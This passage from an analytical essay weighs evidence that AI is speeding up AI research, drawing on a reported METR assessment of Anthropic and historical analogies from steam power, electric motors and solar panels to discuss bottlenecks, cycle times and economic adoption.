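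Manufacturers' claims about electric motors are a reason to treat such reports with caution. In 1901 manufacturers said that electricity had often raised their output by 20% or 30%, but Damron compared cotton mills before and after they electrified and found that output per worker had risen by 10%. Reports of gains in AI research could easily be overstated in the same way. A randomised trial that gave some researchers a newer model and left others with the old one would measure the gain directly, and would show how much researchers gain from an extra point on the index.

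### A doubling at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade.

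Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

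METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

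Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The tests are also becoming less useful as models approach full marks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

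Still, the result goes against what several well-informed people expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could have seen a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clearer with the unreleased models included. Naam's essay lists the lack of visible acceleration among its arguments, but it came out more than five weeks before METR's assessment. That argument now looks weaker, at least for Anthropic.

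### Faster, but is it self-sustaining?

A doubling of the growth rate is not enough to show that acceleration is self-sustaining. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the doubling, but AI companies are still adding chips and staff, and self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if they stopped adding them.

A loop below the threshold can also double growth. If its strength is 0.5 on the table's scale, and staff and computing power keep growing as before, software progress will eventually settle at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 times its old rate. The same calculation applies to savings passed along a supply chain. Growth then stays at the new rate unless the strength keeps rising, in which case growth speeds up. At a strength of one or more, growth would no longer need extra staff or chips to continue.

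Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets the same evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as a sign of much faster progress to come. Because growing computing power also contributes to progress, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers and experiments matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²) to achieve this. They also use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that some of its staff informally report.

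If that acceleration compounds, she argues, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, ideas also get harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. An observer could therefore mistake a temporary surge for the start of runaway progress, as someone looking only at Cornish steam engines could have done in the 1810s.

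Telling them apart requires tracking the growth rate alongside staff, computing power and AI use. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. No public data covers the last category, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

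### The coal cutters of AI research

Steam pumps did little to lower the price of coal because men with picks still had to cut it. Experiments could be a similar bottleneck in AI research. In 2024, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a thousand AI researchers think of a thousand ideas but the company has only enough chips to test fifty, most of the ideas will have to wait.

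Nobody knows how far better thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. They suggest randomly assigning extra staff or computing power to research teams or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing power. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of this point from the public version.

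New software may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI's ability equals training compute multiplied by software quality, but software quality above the level of the compute adds nothing. With 100 units of compute, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 200 adds nothing more. The limit on real software is less strict, but the evidence suggests that efficiency has improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. Similarly, steam engineers could not use high pressure until they had boilers that could hold it. Measuring the gain from new methods at several model sizes would show how tightly compute limits software progress.

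Even with plenty of chips, a company can split research into only so many parallel tasks. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and some of those steps must wait for others. Researchers also duplicate each other's work unless someone coordinates them.

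In the equation for invention, λ accounts for duplicated work, but enough researchers can still produce progress at any speed. Trammell's model adds a ceiling on how many can usefully work at once. If better technology raises the ceiling as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

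AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. A new copy starts with everything the original knew and can share its notes instantly, while a human recruit needs years of education. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and deadline, and measuring when extra agents stop helping. That would also test whether Kremer's lesson about population applies to AI.

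### How long does each cycle take?

Solar panels improved faster than nuclear reactors partly because panel makers could try a change and see the result within weeks. Ord argues that the length of this cycle matters even more for an intelligence explosion, and that most models of one leave it out. The usual equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement helped immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can help build the next one.

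Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to build. The first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times, and so on. After three years, or six generations, capability has grown about two million-fold. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite, because only two generations fit into each year.

Suppose that each generation improves by only a fixed amount but takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, then 1.5, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into 24 months. Ord shows that growth can become infinite only if the cycle time shrinks rapidly towards zero in this way.

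Any real cycle has a minimum length. Some calculations in a training run can't start until others finish, and making a new chip takes about three months in the factory alone. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when companies can't shorten the cycle any further. That makes infinite growth less likely, but growth could still be explosive, as in the first example, where progress is two million-fold in three years. The lesson from solar panels applies to AI too, and the number to track is the time between one model starting to help with research and its successor doing the same.

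### Smeaton's improvements and Watt's

John Smeaton improved Newcomen's engine by adjusting its proportions, while James Watt found a new principle. AI has so far been better at Smeaton's kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

AI is getting better at choosing what to try. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But the models have trouble with debugging, which is a reason to doubt that faster coding amounts to full automation of research.

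If AI mostly makes Smeaton's kind of improvement, the history of steam suggests a burst of progress that slows as the easy adjustments run out. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a serious possibility. But an AI system that only tunes existing methods could still find a new one by trying enough variations. Researchers could check whether this is happening by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. They could also count how many of a company's main advances came from AI.

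### From the laboratory to the economy

Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electric motors, partly because owners had to rebuild their factories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they get most of the benefit.

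The lesson from electric motors applies well to the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

The precedent of slow adoption applies less well inside an AI company, which needs no new building to use its own model and employs people who know how to use it. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress could accelerate in the narrow set of skills needed for AI research while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against a self-reinforcing loop inside AI companies.

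The two are connected by money, however. Electric utilities built ever larger plants while demand grew by 7% a year, and when that growth slowed, they had to charge customers for idle plants. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors fund much of their spending because they expect revenue to keep growing. If customers adopt AI too slowly to justify that spending, companies may have to buy fewer chips even as their software improves. Local opposition can have the same effect, and it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

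To measure the strength of this economic loop, researchers would need to know how much extra funding a company gets when its models improve, and how much more its customers produce when they use those models. The first is hard to separate from the effect of investors' enthusiasm. Measuring the second would require a comparison like Damron's of cotton mills, following the same firms before and after they adopt AI.
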